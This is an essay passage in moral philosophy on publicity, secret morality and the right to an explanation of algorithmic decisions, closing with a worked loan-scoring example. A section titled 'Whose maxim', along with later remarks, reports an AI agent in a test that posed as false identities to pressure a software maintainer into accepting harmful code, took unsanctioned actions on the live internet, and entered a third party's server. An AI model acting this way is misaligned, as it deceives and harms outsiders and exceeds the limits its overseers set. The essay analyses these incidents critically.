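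G. A. Cohen objected that valid principles need not be verifiable. Suppose a couple should share the housework fairly, and the husband says his back hurts too much for him to wash up. Nobody else can tell how bad the pain is, but the principle still applies to him and requires a good-faith effort. By the same reasoning, a bank should not discriminate even if its model is too complicated for any outsider to verify whether it does. Defenders of Rawls can answer that assurance matters more when complying is harder, because people who make large sacrifices want to know that others are making them too.

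Sissela Bok, in *Lying* (1978), applied the idea to individual choices. A person tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative, then weigh the reasons on each side, and finally ask how a public of reasonable people would respond to the justification, taking in the perspective of those who would be deceived. Bok didn't trust liars to judge by private conscience, because they tend to overrate their own motives and overlook the damage to trust. For most lies, then, her test helps the liar see that the lie is wrong, but what makes it wrong is what it does to people. She treats deception by governments differently and accepts only practices that people can debate and consent to in advance. Her example is the use of unmarked police cars to discourage speeding. In such cases openness affects whether the police may use the practice at all, because without it the drivers have not consented.

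In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The objections have to come from individuals, so the small gains of many people do not simply add up to outweigh a serious burden on one. For Scanlon, being justifiable to others is what makes an act right, but nobody has to *receive* the justification. A surgeon who operates properly on an unconscious man acts rightly because there are reasons that would justify the operation to him, even if he dies without hearing them.

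Jürgen Habermas comes closest to requiring an actual conversation. According to the discourse principle in his *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. This test is also hypothetical, since it asks what people could agree to. But Habermas denies that a philosopher or an official can work out the result alone, because people have to speak for their own interests and may come to see those interests differently after hearing from others. For Habermas, therefore, actual openness has no dependable substitute. However, the principle concerns general norms, and including everyone a norm might affect raises Goodin's problem of the boundless electorate again.

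### The case for secret morality

Henry Sidgwick denied that morality has to be fit for publicity. As a utilitarian, he judged acts by how much happiness they produce, which can depend on whether other people find out about them. An act can therefore be right if it stays secret and wrong if it becomes known.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick compares celibacy with lying. Either would be disastrous if everyone practised it, but both may be harmless when they are rare. We can safely tell everyone that celibacy is permissible because most people want to marry anyway. But if we told everyone that lying is sometimes permissible, they would become less reluctant to lie. A utilitarian therefore has reason to tell only the few who can use that permission well. Sidgwick added that the doctrine of secret morality should also remain fairly secret, and Luban calls the result "conspiratorial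 utilitarianism". Sidgwick thought the need for secrecy about lying would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians. The philosopher Adrian Piper has argued that secrecy might be useful even there, because people cannot easily make plans together if they know that anyone may break a promise when a utilitarian calculation favours it.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They accept that consequentialism, the wider family of views that judge acts by their results, sometimes makes it right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and they use this to explain why such acts seem wrong to us. Suppose a doctor tells a dying man that his son survived the crash that in fact killed him. The man dies comforted, and nobody finds out. We disapprove, which is good, because patients need to be able to rely on a public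 rule against doctors lying. But if our disapproval exists to support that rule, it is weak evidence that this particular lie was wrong.

Brad Hooker, one of their targets, replied in *Publicity in morality*. Hooker is a rule-consequentialist, so he judges acts by the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. He holds that moral rules must be suitable for being widely known, taught to children, and used to guide how people behave and react, and so for justifying one's behaviour to others. "Doctors may lie when nobody will find out" is not such a rule, because patients who knew of it would doubt all good news. On Hooker's view, the doctor therefore acts wrongly even if nobody will ever find out.

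The two sides disagree about what morality is for. One side sees it as partly a practice of justifying ourselves to one another, so a justification that fails once others hear it does not count. The other thinks morality simply ranks outcomes, and sees no reason why the best outcome should always be one we can announce. Hooker's requirement does not refute this second view, because it assumes the view is false.

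The dispute matters less for autonomous systems, because even a utilitarian should rarely rely on secrecy there. A doctor may keep a single lie to herself, but a hospital program that tells comforting lies whenever they seem useful would tell thousands, engineers would have written or trained the policy, and the logs would record it. The secret would probably come out, and then no patient in that hospital could trust anything the program said. The people estimating the benefits of secrecy would also often be those who profit from it. This argument depends on these circumstances, so it doesn't refute Sidgwick's principle, but it gives his followers a strong practical reason to adopt only automated policies they could defend in public.

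### Public justification of algorithms

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, starts from the problem that the idea of accountability doesn't settle whose standards a justification must meet. A bank is accountable to a refused applicant if it has to justify the refusal to her and may face a sanction when she finds the justification inadequate. But the bank could appeal to the past success of its machine-learning methods, to a psychometric test, or even to divine providence. Accountability becomes an empty formality if the bank's own standards decide whether this is good enough, but if the applicant's do, one person with unusual beliefs can block even the most accurate and responsible system.

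Binns proposes to settle such conflicts by public reason, an idea he takes from Rawls and others. Those who hold power over people should justify it by principles that all reasonable members of the society can accept. Equality of opportunity qualifies as such a principle, but providence doesn't, because an atheist can reasonably reject it. The requirement also covers questions of evidence, such as whether a bank can refuse someone credit based on a correlation alone or should understand the cause. Of the three grounds, public reason fits mainly under the procedural one.

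A common objection to public reason is that people disagree about justice almost as much as they disagree about religion. In lending, one reasonable person may want the bank to refuse men and women at equal rates, and another may want it to make mistakes about them at equal rates. Both appeal to equality, but a model often can't meet both demands. Public reason can rule out some bad justifications, but several good ones may remain, and the applicant may sincerely accept a different one from the bank's.

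In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) ask institutions to declare their choices and leave them open to criticism. Design publicity means giving the public what it needs to judge whether an algorithm's decisions are justified, without requiring anyone to understand the inside of the model. The institution states the system's goal, how it translated that goal into something a computer can measure, how well the system performs, and whether the institution applies it consistently.

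They give the example of a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists without too much disruption. The vendor treats admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, and trains the system to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose 50,000 people come to a match and one of them is a terrorist. A system that lets everybody in makes one mistake, while one that stops the terrorist and ten innocent fans makes ten. By the vendor's measure the first system is better, which is absurd for a security system. People who knew only that the goal was security would never notice the problem, but a security expert could spot it as soon as the vendor declared how it counts mistakes.

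Openness matters here mostly because it lets people find out whether the design is any good. But Loi and colleagues also claim that if an institution neither declares how it translated a value into a measure nor offers a reason to accept the translation, the system's decisions are not even presumptively justified. That gives disclosure itself some weight. On this view, a stadium that chose a sensible measure but kept it secret would still lack a justification. It seems more accurate to say that the stadium may have a justification it has not given, and that the fans may complain about not being given one even if the measure turns out to be excellent.

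Consistency means that an institution follows the design it declared. If a hospital allocates a scarce treatment by lottery but sets the lottery aside when the head physician's son needs the treatment, its declared design is fair but it hasn't followed it. Loi and colleagues hold that when an institution consistently applies a justified design, the individual decisions are procedurally just, including those based on mistaken predictions.

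### Lazar's argument that authority requires publicity

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) gives the clearest argument that publicity is constitutive. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. Algorithms let a few people exercise power over many, and some of it amounts to governing, for example when a platform decides which speech to remove. Governing power is normally acceptable only if it serves good ends, follows proper procedures, and belongs to people who have a right to it. Lazar argues that the second and third conditions require publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether those who govern them meet the conditions.

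Lazar supports this with a hypothetical case. A town decides to appoint 100 special constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies only them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish that you didn't drop. A constable's order would give you some reason to obey, but she cannot prove she is one. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed, because it appointed her in secret.

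One could object that the constable does have authority and you merely have a good excuse for ignoring her, as you would with a police officer who had left her badge at home. But the officer is not a counterexample, because Lazar requires only that authority can be checked. Someone can look up the officer's appointment, while nobody could ever confirm the constable's. Lazar's story is persuasive about authority to give orders, but it shows less about acts that would be wrong whoever authorised them, secretly or publicly, such as breaking into a server.

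Lazar also argues from equality. He says that if you cannot tell whether you are being treated as an equal, you are not, because social relations consist partly in how the people in them understand them. A woman whose employer pays her the same as her male colleagues gets equal pay even if she never sees the payroll, but she has to take her employer's word for it. This dependence is itself a kind of inequality, which Lazar's argument covers and a comparison of salaries would miss.

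The explanations he demands are often simple. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It spread their income evenly over time. If someone earned A$26,000 in half a year and then lost their job, averaging over 26 fortnights would give them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing and claimed benefits. Citizens could see that this rule was wrong without any technical knowledge, but they needed to know which rule the government was applying and who had approved it.

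Some critics think accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a poorly understood treatment over a well-understood one if it worked better. Lazar replies that doctors can test treatments in trials, that patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and that both want the patient to recover. These conditions often don't hold when a government or a platform exercises power over people. He adds that we would have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator.

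The main difficulty for the claim about affected parties is that Lazar's duties of explanation are owed first to the political community, and the person subject to a decision is often only one member of it. This helps him answer the objection that applicants would game a system they understood, because those in power can explain it to elected representatives in confidence. But it also excludes some people who are badly affected. In his own example, an army that uses AI against an enemy owes an explanation to its own citizens' representatives but not to the enemy. The argument would not entitle the laboratory's administrator to an explanation either, because the company did not govern her. Lazar allows that individuals may have further claims, but these need a separate defence.

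### Whose maxim

All these versions of the publicity test assume that someone has an aim or policy to declare. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that during one of its tests an AI agent had used false online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

The agent's conduct fails the test when stated as a policy, because nobody can win over a maintainer by announcing, "I will pose as several people who want you to approve my code." The maintainer would have very good reason to resist, so the policy also fails Luban's repaired version of the test.

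But a maxim depends on how the agent understands the situation. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of a simulated exercise, its principle may have been closer to "deceive invented people in a test", which it could have announced openly without defeating its purpose. It may also have had no stable principle. AISI found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, involving more than one model, which fits an occasional choice of means at least as well as a settled aim. We can still say that nobody could openly defend this kind of conduct, but it is much less clear that the agent acted on a wrongful maxim.

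The developer's maxim was presumably to build a model that can finish difficult tasks and let outside testers find out what it does. The deployer was AISI, whose maxim was presumably to learn how dangerous such agents are by giving them hard security challenges. Both can declare these aims openly and still achieve them. Loi and colleagues think that a system's designers and users should have the same goals, because otherwise the system does not respond to the reasons of the people who are supposed to control it. Here the goals may well have been compatible, and neither included deceiving a maintainer. The only maxim that fails the test therefore belongs to the agent, if it belongs to anyone. On Coeckelbergh's view, however, an AI system cannot be answerable for what it does.

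The test is better applied to the permission under which a system acts. Someone decides which tools an agent gets, whether it can contact strangers, and who monitors it. An operator could declare this in advance: "Our agents can contact you, and we have not ruled out that they will deceive you." The declaration would not stop the operator from running its tests, so Kant's formula does not rule out the permission. Scanlon's principle does, because a maintainer could reasonably reject a rule that exposed him to this risk when the operator could have isolated the agents or supervised them closely with modest effort. Whether AISI's arrangements fell under such a rule depends on its safeguards. But unlike the agent's maxim, the permission came from people, and the maintainer can ask them why they gave it.

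## The right to an explanation

The maintainer can ask AISI's staff why they let an agent contact strangers, but he has a right to an answer only if they would wrong him by keeping silent. Coeckelbergh's argument covered people who "rightfully" ask, but it didn't specify who they are. P1, the premise that affected parties have a claim to know what was done to them and why, therefore needs an argument that shows who has this right. Several philosophers offer one, mostly with people like the loan applicant in mind.

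It is easier to show that explanations are useful than that anyone has a right to them. The applicant would find it useful if the bank sent an employee to her home to go through her file, but she has no right to that. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses a test for rights from Scanlon. Because a right restricts what decision-makers may do, it must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, and protect it better than the alternatives would. The burdens it imposes must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement.

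### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh wants to protect people's interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after one's own interests within an institution. People exercise it when they have a say in the rules, plan their behaviour to meet them, and get mistakes or unfair treatment corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because the authorities arrest and execute him without ever telling him the charge. Her real-life example is Washington, D.C., which set out to improve its schools in 2009 and introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its teachers. The city fired some teachers partly because of their scores, and those teachers could find nobody to explain why.

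Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some institutions are hierarchical and non-voluntary. The people in charge hold power over others who cannot avoid the institution, or who could avoid it only by giving up something as important as credit.
2. Such an institution is legitimate and fair only if the people subject to it can engage in informed self-advocacy.
3. When its rules or algorithms are opaque, they cannot do this without explanations.
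4. Decision-makers can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So the people subject to the institution have a right to explanations from its decision-makers.

The second premise is most convincing for punishment. A state should not fine a driver for speeding if he had no way to find out the speed limit. For loans and jobs, the premise relies on fair competition, which supports it less well because applicants who all know equally little still compete on equal terms. Vredenburgh partly accepts this, since she allows more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits than when it distributes harms or things people are entitled to.

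To influence a rule or challenge a decision, she argues, people need a "normative explanation", a justification that states the rule and the main reasons for it or for applying it in this case. To plan ahead, they need a causal explanation, but of the world more than of the model. The bank would tell applicants which rules it uses and which behaviors generally make people likely to repay. It would not have to trace how the program reached any particular refusal.

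One could object to the third premise by arguing that people need only evidence of unfairness, which is easier to provide. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint using that one piece of evidence. Vredenburgh replies that most people don't have a lawyer in the family to help them. They would not know what a score is supposed to measure, so they could not say that the test measures it badly.

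This is true, but a free lawyer would have helped the other applicants as much as an explanation would. The example therefore supports a right to expert help at least as strongly as a right to explanation. Vredenburgh wants both, and she needs the experts to defend her fourth premise, because explanations have to be true and usable, and tailoring them to each person would be expensive. She proposes that decision-makers describe their rules at a high level and that free experts help people apply the description to their own case. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. An expert who sees hundreds of such notices can also spot patterns that no single claimant could.

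Some systems may be too complex to describe usefully, even at a high level. Vredenburgh thinks an institution must not use such a system if it distributes serious harms or entitlements and people have no way to learn how to comply with its rules.

### Trust and incomplete consent

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base a different argument on informed consent, which they assume companies normally need to process personal data. A learning system may use the data in ways that nobody can foresee when a user accepts the terms of service, so she cannot be fully informed. Her consent has to rest partly on trust that the company will act accountably when something unforeseen happens. The company can give her evidence of this by committing to explain later what it did. They conclude that her consent is incomplete without a right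 to explanations after the fact, which the company has to provide.

Kim and Routledge distinguish two rights to an explanation. People whom a company has harmed or wronged have a right to a *remedial* explanation. For example, when Jamie Hansson and her husband applied for the Apple Card in 2019, he received a credit limit twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge argue that Hansson needs a specific explanation to find out who should correct what, and that a genuine apology includes such an explanation. Users who have suffered no harm have a right to an *updating* explanation on request, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting the company. This second right supports the first, because people often cannot tell whether a company has wronged them until it explains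 what it did.

A general description of the model may not be enough to explain an individual applicant's score. Suppose a lender scores applicants by multiplying each characteristic by a weight and adding the results. Income has a weight of 0.8 and length of credit history has a weight of 0.3, and the lender measures both in standard deviations from the average. A general description would list income as the more important factor. But if an applicant's income is exactly average and her credit history is 2.5 standard deviations below average, her income contributes nothing and her credit history lowers her score by 0.75, so she needs an explanation that covers her credit history.

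The argument's weak point is its reliance on consent. Kim and Routledge acknowledge that the right loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary. A tax authority does not need people's consent to check their returns. If its program flags a man for fraud, he has little claim to an explanation under this argument, yet his claim seems stronger than that of someone who wonders why she saw a shoe advertisement.

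Trust also may not require explanations. Passengers trust airlines mainly because inspectors check the planes and crashes are rare. A company that deceives its users could also give them deceptive explanations, so an explanation reassures people only if they have another reason to believe it. The argument shows that explaining oneself is a good way to earn trust, but not that people have a right to an explanation.

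### Planning a life

Suppose a system makes almost no mistakes and everyone trusts it with good reason. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines a program called GOV-1 that selects candidates for all government jobs from a questionnaire. It chooses better than any committee, applicants can have a decision reviewed, and the government takes responsibility for errors. But nobody knows how the program weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether she should work for higher grades, spend a term abroad or stay in the student union, or how much free time she can spare for learning the sitar.

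The interest at stake is autonomy, people's ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. Vaassen argues that to plan for life-changing decisions, people need to know how to influence them, and that an opaque system by definition hides this. So opacity can undermine their autonomy even when the system is fair, accurate and accountable.

An explanation protects this interest by describing which changes in the input reliably change the outcome. Applicants should know that almost nobody gets a government job without a degree, but they don't need to know that a Twitter handle without numerals might improve one narrow group's chances by 0.02 per cent. The government could look for reliable patterns by altering the answers on the questionnaire, much as LIME alters inputs. It should also offer applicants several routes to success, because the smallest change by the program's measure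 may be the hardest for a particular person. Vaassen says little about who has the duty to explain, but presumably it falls on whoever uses the system to make the decisions.

He acknowledges that publishing the criteria has drawbacks. Applicants can game them, for instance by joining a debating club only because GOV-1 rewards membership. If GOV-1 rewards attendance at expensive private universities, publishing that fact mostly helps people who can afford them.

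A bigger difficulty is that people often plan their lives in ignorance without anyone wronging them. A novelist may spend four years on a book without knowing what publishers will want when she finishes, and the publishers don't owe her a forecast. The student's complaint is stronger because GOV-1 controls every government job. If she could apply to fifty employers with different secret criteria, her ignorance of any one employer's criteria would matter little. Vredenburgh similarly thinks that personalised explanations of credit decisions matter less if banks use several different scoring models. Autonomy therefore supports a duty to explain mainly when the decision is important and people have few alternatives.

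### Understanding what happened

Planning does not help someone who can no longer do anything about a decision. Rubel, Castro and Pham describe such a case in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*. In 2015 an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and she wanted him to move into her apartment. The manager of her complex ran a background check with a product called CrimSAFE, which reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no details, even to the manager. Mikhail had no criminal convictions. The manager turned him down, and Arroyo could not contest the record because she did not know what it supposedly contained.

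Rubel and colleagues think that respect for autonomy gives people claims to two kinds of information. One kind supports practical agency, the ability to act on one's values. A person has a claim to it when a system has restricted what she can do, the effects on her life are serious, and the information would let her correct or soften them. An Arkansas woman was in this position after a background-check company confused her with someone of the same name in Illinois who had been charged with a drug offence. She needed to know how the company matched names and where it got its data. She also needed the power to correct the record, but the company said it could not change its sources. She later found that at least ten other companies had false reports about her.

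The other kind supports cognitive agency, the ability to understand one's situation and decide what to think of it. This claim requires only that the stakes are high. It is usually easier to satisfy. Arroyo, for example, could make sense of the refusal if she knew that it came from an automated check, that such checks have serious limitations, and that this one ignored her son's condition. Both claims become stronger when a system purports to judge people for things they are responsible for, such as crimes.

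To support the cognitive claim, Rubel and colleagues compare withholding information with telling a kind lie. The lie can wrong a person even if it doesn't change what she does, because it stops her from understanding her own life. But while a doctor who lies to a patient about her illness wrongs her, a stranger who happens to know about it and says nothing probably doesn't. The company behind CrimSAFE and the apartment manager differ from the stranger because they caused the situation Arroyo is trying to understand. So the claim is plausible against the people who produced or used the decision, but much less so against anyone else who holds relevant information.

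A critic could say that algorithms affect so much of our lives that these principles would entitle us to endless information. Rubel and colleagues answer that song recommendations do not restrict anyone's practical agency, that insurance premiums are a borderline case, and that other considerations can outweigh any claim to information. These limits make their position easy to defend, but they leave people with weaker claims than what is usually meant by a right.

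### Whether the explanations exist

All four arguments assume that somebody can provide the explanations. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts this. She agrees that explanations could make decisions more transparent, help people judge fairness and wider social harm, and protect their autonomy. To do so, they would have to identify difference makers, the facts without which the decision would have gone another way. The bank might tell a mortgage applicant that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. That may be enough to help her avoid another refusal, but to judge whether this one was fair, she also needs to know *why* loan history counts. A long history may be a sign that someone borrows responsibly, or it may only correlate with wealth.

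Taylor raises three problems. First, it is unclear whether engineers can reliably find the difference makers in complex models. Second, an automated system has no reasons in the human sense, so it makes no sense to ask it for them. Third, taking the demand seriously would require us to scrutinise banks, schools, hospitals and police forces far more closely than we ever scrutinised their human staff, which is a heavy burden for a right to justify.

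The problem about reasons is less serious than it looks, because the applicant can ask the bank. Its employees chose what the model should predict and which data to use, and they judged the results good enough. Taylor accepts that a system may have reasons "by proxy" in this way, but points out that companies often keep them secret. This is no argument against a right to explanation, which is partly meant to end such secrecy. The case is harder when nobody chose loan history as a factor and the model came to use it because it predicts repayment. The bank can still tell the applicant this, and she can then raise Binns's question of whether a correlation is enough.

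The burden of explaining decisions depends on how much detail people can demand. It would be enormous if every bank had to give a full causal history of each refusal, but defenders of the right mostly ask for less. Vredenburgh points out that several legal systems already require employers and public bodies to give reasons, which suggests that the burden is bearable. The problem of identifying which factors made a difference to a decision is harder to dismiss, and its seriousness depends on how well current methods work.

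Taylor recommends that we judge automated systems by their outcomes rather than by explanations. If a system consistently favours the rich, we can act on that without finding out why. This is good advice for harms to groups, because an auditor who compares 10,000 decisions can discover discrimination that no single explanation would reveal. Suppose, however, that the auditor finds that a bank treats men and women equally and that 97% of its decisions are correct. The bank passes the audit, but an applicant with a receipt showing she repaid her €4,000 debt is still among the 3% it got wrong. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve all the purposes explanations were meant to serve. It seems to serve fairness between groups better than explanations do, but it does very little for a person who wants to correct a mistake or plan her next application.

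### Rare cases

Even if explanations are possible, a critic can deny that anyone has a right to them. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right that follows from public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that in most cases such rights are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure the benefits people want from them. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to justify something as weighty as a right.

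They have a point about alternatives. The free lawyer in Behm's case and the auditor in the bank's case both do what people often expect explanations to do. But the conclusion about rarity doesn't follow so easily. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 mortgage applicants a year, and 50 of the refusals rest on mistakes that only the applicant could notice. The bank can't write only to those 50, because if it knew who they were it would already have corrected the mistakes, so it has to offer everyone an explanation. If each one costs €2, the bank spends €20,000, or €400 for each mistake that comes to light, assuming all 50 applicants speak up. That is reasonable when someone's home is at stake, but a music service that spent €400 to correct one bad recommendation would be wasting its money. So whether rare cases can support a right depends on the stakes and the cost, and their being scattered is a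 reason to explain every refusal.

Neither an audit nor a better model would reliably catch these 50 mistakes, because the bank's records show an unpaid debt, the program handles the records correctly, and only the applicant has the receipt. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that she doesn't need an explanation for this, as long as the bank lets her read her file and correct it. That would work just as well if the file had twelve entries, but if it had 600, she would have to check all of them without knowing which one led the bank to refuse her the mortgage.

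### Human and machine judgment

Karlan and Kugelberg also complain that supporters of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for others in similar areas of policy, and cannot defend the distinction. The dispute is older. Vaassen reports that John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that human and bureaucratic decisions can be as complex and mysterious as those of machines. We rely on judges without understanding how their brains work. When a committee rejects a job candidate, it may say that her references were unconvincing, and nobody asks for scans of the members' brains. Demanding full access to the workings of an AI system would be a double standard.

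This is a good objection to requiring full access, but none of the four arguments requires it. Vredenburgh asks for an institution's rules and reasons, and she applies her argument to human bureaucracies such as Josef K.'s court as much as to algorithms. Vaassen thinks people should know the reliable patterns in what a decision-maker accepts and rejects, whether the decision-maker is a committee or a program. Committee members may sincerely blame a candidate's references when they in fact have an unconscious bias against foreign-sounding names, and comparing many applications could expose this. If there is a double standard here, it would be better to hold committees to the higher standard too.

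Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, as Taylor notes, defend holding automated systems to an even higher standard of transparency than human beings. Kim and Routledge reject double standards but think that algorithms are special in one respect. A surgeon can describe an operation fairly completely in advance, they argue, while a company cannot predict what its learning system will do. But they agreed earlier with the philosopher Onora O'Neill that patients can never be fully informed either, so the difference is at most one of degree.

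Practical differences between people and programs are better reasons for a higher standard. As Rubel and colleagues point out, we have a lifetime of experience with human weaknesses and much less with those of algorithms. Most people know that a tired judge may be careless, but few would guess that a background check could confuse them with a namesake in another state. A program's mistakes can also affect more people. A loan officer with an odd dislike of short job histories affects a few hundred applicants, who can try another branch, whereas a program makes the same mistake in every branch. Programs are also easier to test. A bank can run the same application twice and change only the applicant's sex, but a loan officer given both versions would remember the first when reading the second.

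However, these are reasons to test programs more thoroughly and to demand better evidence about them. They don't show that the person affected has a different claim. If the bank refused the applicant because of the €4,000 debt, she needs to know that whether a clerk or a program made the decision. A right that applied only to automated decisions would also be easy to avoid, because the bank could pay someone to click "confirm".

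### How far the right reaches

Together, the arguments for a right to an explanation are strongest when a decision has serious consequences, the person cannot easily go elsewhere, and an explanation would let her correct something, plan better or understand what happened to her. They do not support a right to an explanation of every decision that affects us. A mortgage applicant usually meets these conditions. Someone who wants a store's credit card and could get a similar one from six other stores may not. The small seller whom a shopping site moved to the ninth page meets them if most of her customers come through that site, although the operators may reasonably keep their description general to prevent people from manipulating the ranking.

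These arguments are harder to apply to third parties. Vredenburgh's argument, like Lazar's, hardly applies to the laboratory's administrator, because the company did not govern her. Vaassen's argument is about influencing decisions that shape one's life, and the administrator wants to influence this decision only to keep the agent out.

Kim and Routledge also give a right to updating explanations to people whose data only helped to train a system. Someone who clicks on pictures of traffic lights to prove she is human may want to know whether the military uses her answers. The administrator contributed no data and consented to nothing, so the main argument from trust does not apply to her either. But one of their reasons for remedial explanations does not depend on consent. If the company wronged her, it owes her an apology, and a proper apology includes an explanation of what happened.

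The argument of Rubel and colleagues clearly covers some third parties. The apartment manager's decision was about Mikhail, but his mother lost the chance to look after him at home, and Rubel and colleagues think she has a claim to information too. On their view, a person's claim depends on how heavily a system affects their life. This supports Arroyo's claim more than that of the administrator, who has lost control of one data file for a night.

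The administrator's claim is better explained by ordinary morality. A driver who scrapes a parked car should leave a note, although he never made a decision about its owner and has no authority over her. He should write down what happened and how to reach him, but need not explain why he misjudged the distance. Similarly, the company should tell the administrator that its agent entered her server, which password it used, what it copied, and who will deal with the consequences. She has less need to know why the model tried the password, which matters to her mainly because it could happen again. The company can address that concern by telling her what it has changed.

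According to P1, affected parties should know both what was done to them and why. The case for telling third parties what was done is much stronger than the case for telling them why.

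## What an account of an autonomous decision must contain

A claim to an account is worth little if nobody can write one that the recipient can use. P2 assumes that those responsible can write such an account, and a very simple decision shows what that would require.

Suppose a lender's program scores each applicant by doubling her yearly income in thousands of euros and subtracting 15 for every payment she has missed in the last two years. It approves the loan if the score is at least 50. One applicant earns €40,000 and, according to the lender's records, has missed three payments. Her score is 2 × 40 − 15 × 3 = 35, so the program refuses her. The lender could send her an account with six parts.

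| Part | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| Notice | On 3 March our program refused your application. No employee looked at it. |
| Facts | We used an income of €40,000, from your payslips, and three missed payments (last April, May and November), from a credit bureau. |
| Rule | We double your income in thousands and subtract 15 for each missed payment. You needed 50 and scored 35. |
| What would have changed it | We would have approved the loan if you had missed only two payments, or if you had earned €47,500. |
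| Who answers for it | Our head of lending is responsible for this decision. Her name and telephone number are below. |
| How to contest it | Send her your evidence within 30 days. She can correct our records and reverse the refusal. |

In fact, the applicant paid on time in November and has a bank statement to prove it. She would have scored exactly 50 with two missed payments, so she was refused the loan because of one false entry.

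The applicant needs the notice because she may not know that a program made the decision, even though she knows that she applied. Some of her legal rights depend on whether a program made it. The list of facts lets her find the error. It should also give the source of each fact, because if the lender corrects only its own copy, the credit bureau will send the false entry to the next lender.

She can see from the rule that one missed payment cancels out €7,500 of income. Lenders with more complicated rules often list the main factors instead, but the order of the factors depends on whom they compare her with. Suppose the average applicant earns €60,000 and has missed one payment, which gives a score of 105. She scores 70 points less, 40 because of her income and 30 because of her missed payments, so her income is the main factor. But if the lender compares her with people who only just qualify,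 who earn €35,000 on average and have missed one payment, the score to compare with is 55. Her income then gains her 10 points and her missed payments lose her 30. Both comparisons are correct, but a lender that reported only the top factor would direct her to her income in the first case and to her missed payments, which include the false entry, in the second.

The statement about two missed payments or €47,500 is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different to change the outcome. The applicant can use it without doing any arithmetic. However, the lender chooses which differences to mention. If it had mentioned only the €47,500, she might have looked for a better-paid job and never learned of the November entry. A counterfactual explanation also may not hold for future applications, because the lender can change its criteria. If it raises its cut-off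 to 60 next year, someone with two missed payments will need to earn €45,000.

Counterfactuals can also reveal more than a lender intends. Anyone who knows that this lender's rule only adds and subtracts can use the two examples to work out the income it requires in every case, which is €25,000 plus €7,500 for each missed payment. Two examples would reveal almost nothing about a rule with 200 inputs.

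The last two parts of the account matter because several organisations contributed to the refusal. The credit bureau supplied the false entry and another company may have written the program, so each could send the applicant to the others. The lender should answer to her because it chose to rely on both. The person who reviews her complaint also needs the power to change the record, since someone who could only rerun the program would get 35 again.

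### Large neural networks

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the data and hardware it used. Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others.

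In the loan example, the formula provides functional transparency. An engineer who reads the code might discover that it counts a payment as missed if it arrives a minute after midnight, which the formula doesn't show. But only a record of the run shows that the program read a 3 where it should have read a 2. With that record, the applicant can win her complaint without knowing anything about the code.

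Creel gives a more harmful example of a data problem. Some programs that predict reoffending use a defendant's number of prior arrests. If the police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same crimes, the scores will be biased, but nobody could discover this from the algorithm or the code without also knowing how the police collected the data.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a large neural network that reads two years of the applicant's bank transactions. The engineers know how the network learned, but they don't know the rule it learned in any form they could write down for her. In a smaller network, as Creel notes, they could follow one input through thousands of artificial neurons and predict the result. They still wouldn't know how much each neuron contributed or why the network classifies correctly. So the lender could have a perfect record of the run and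 still be unable to state the rule.

The network makes some parts of the account harder to write than others. The lender can still tell the applicant that a program refused her, who is responsible, and how to complain. It can also give her the list of transactions, but it is hard to say which ones mattered because the network has no input called "missed payments".

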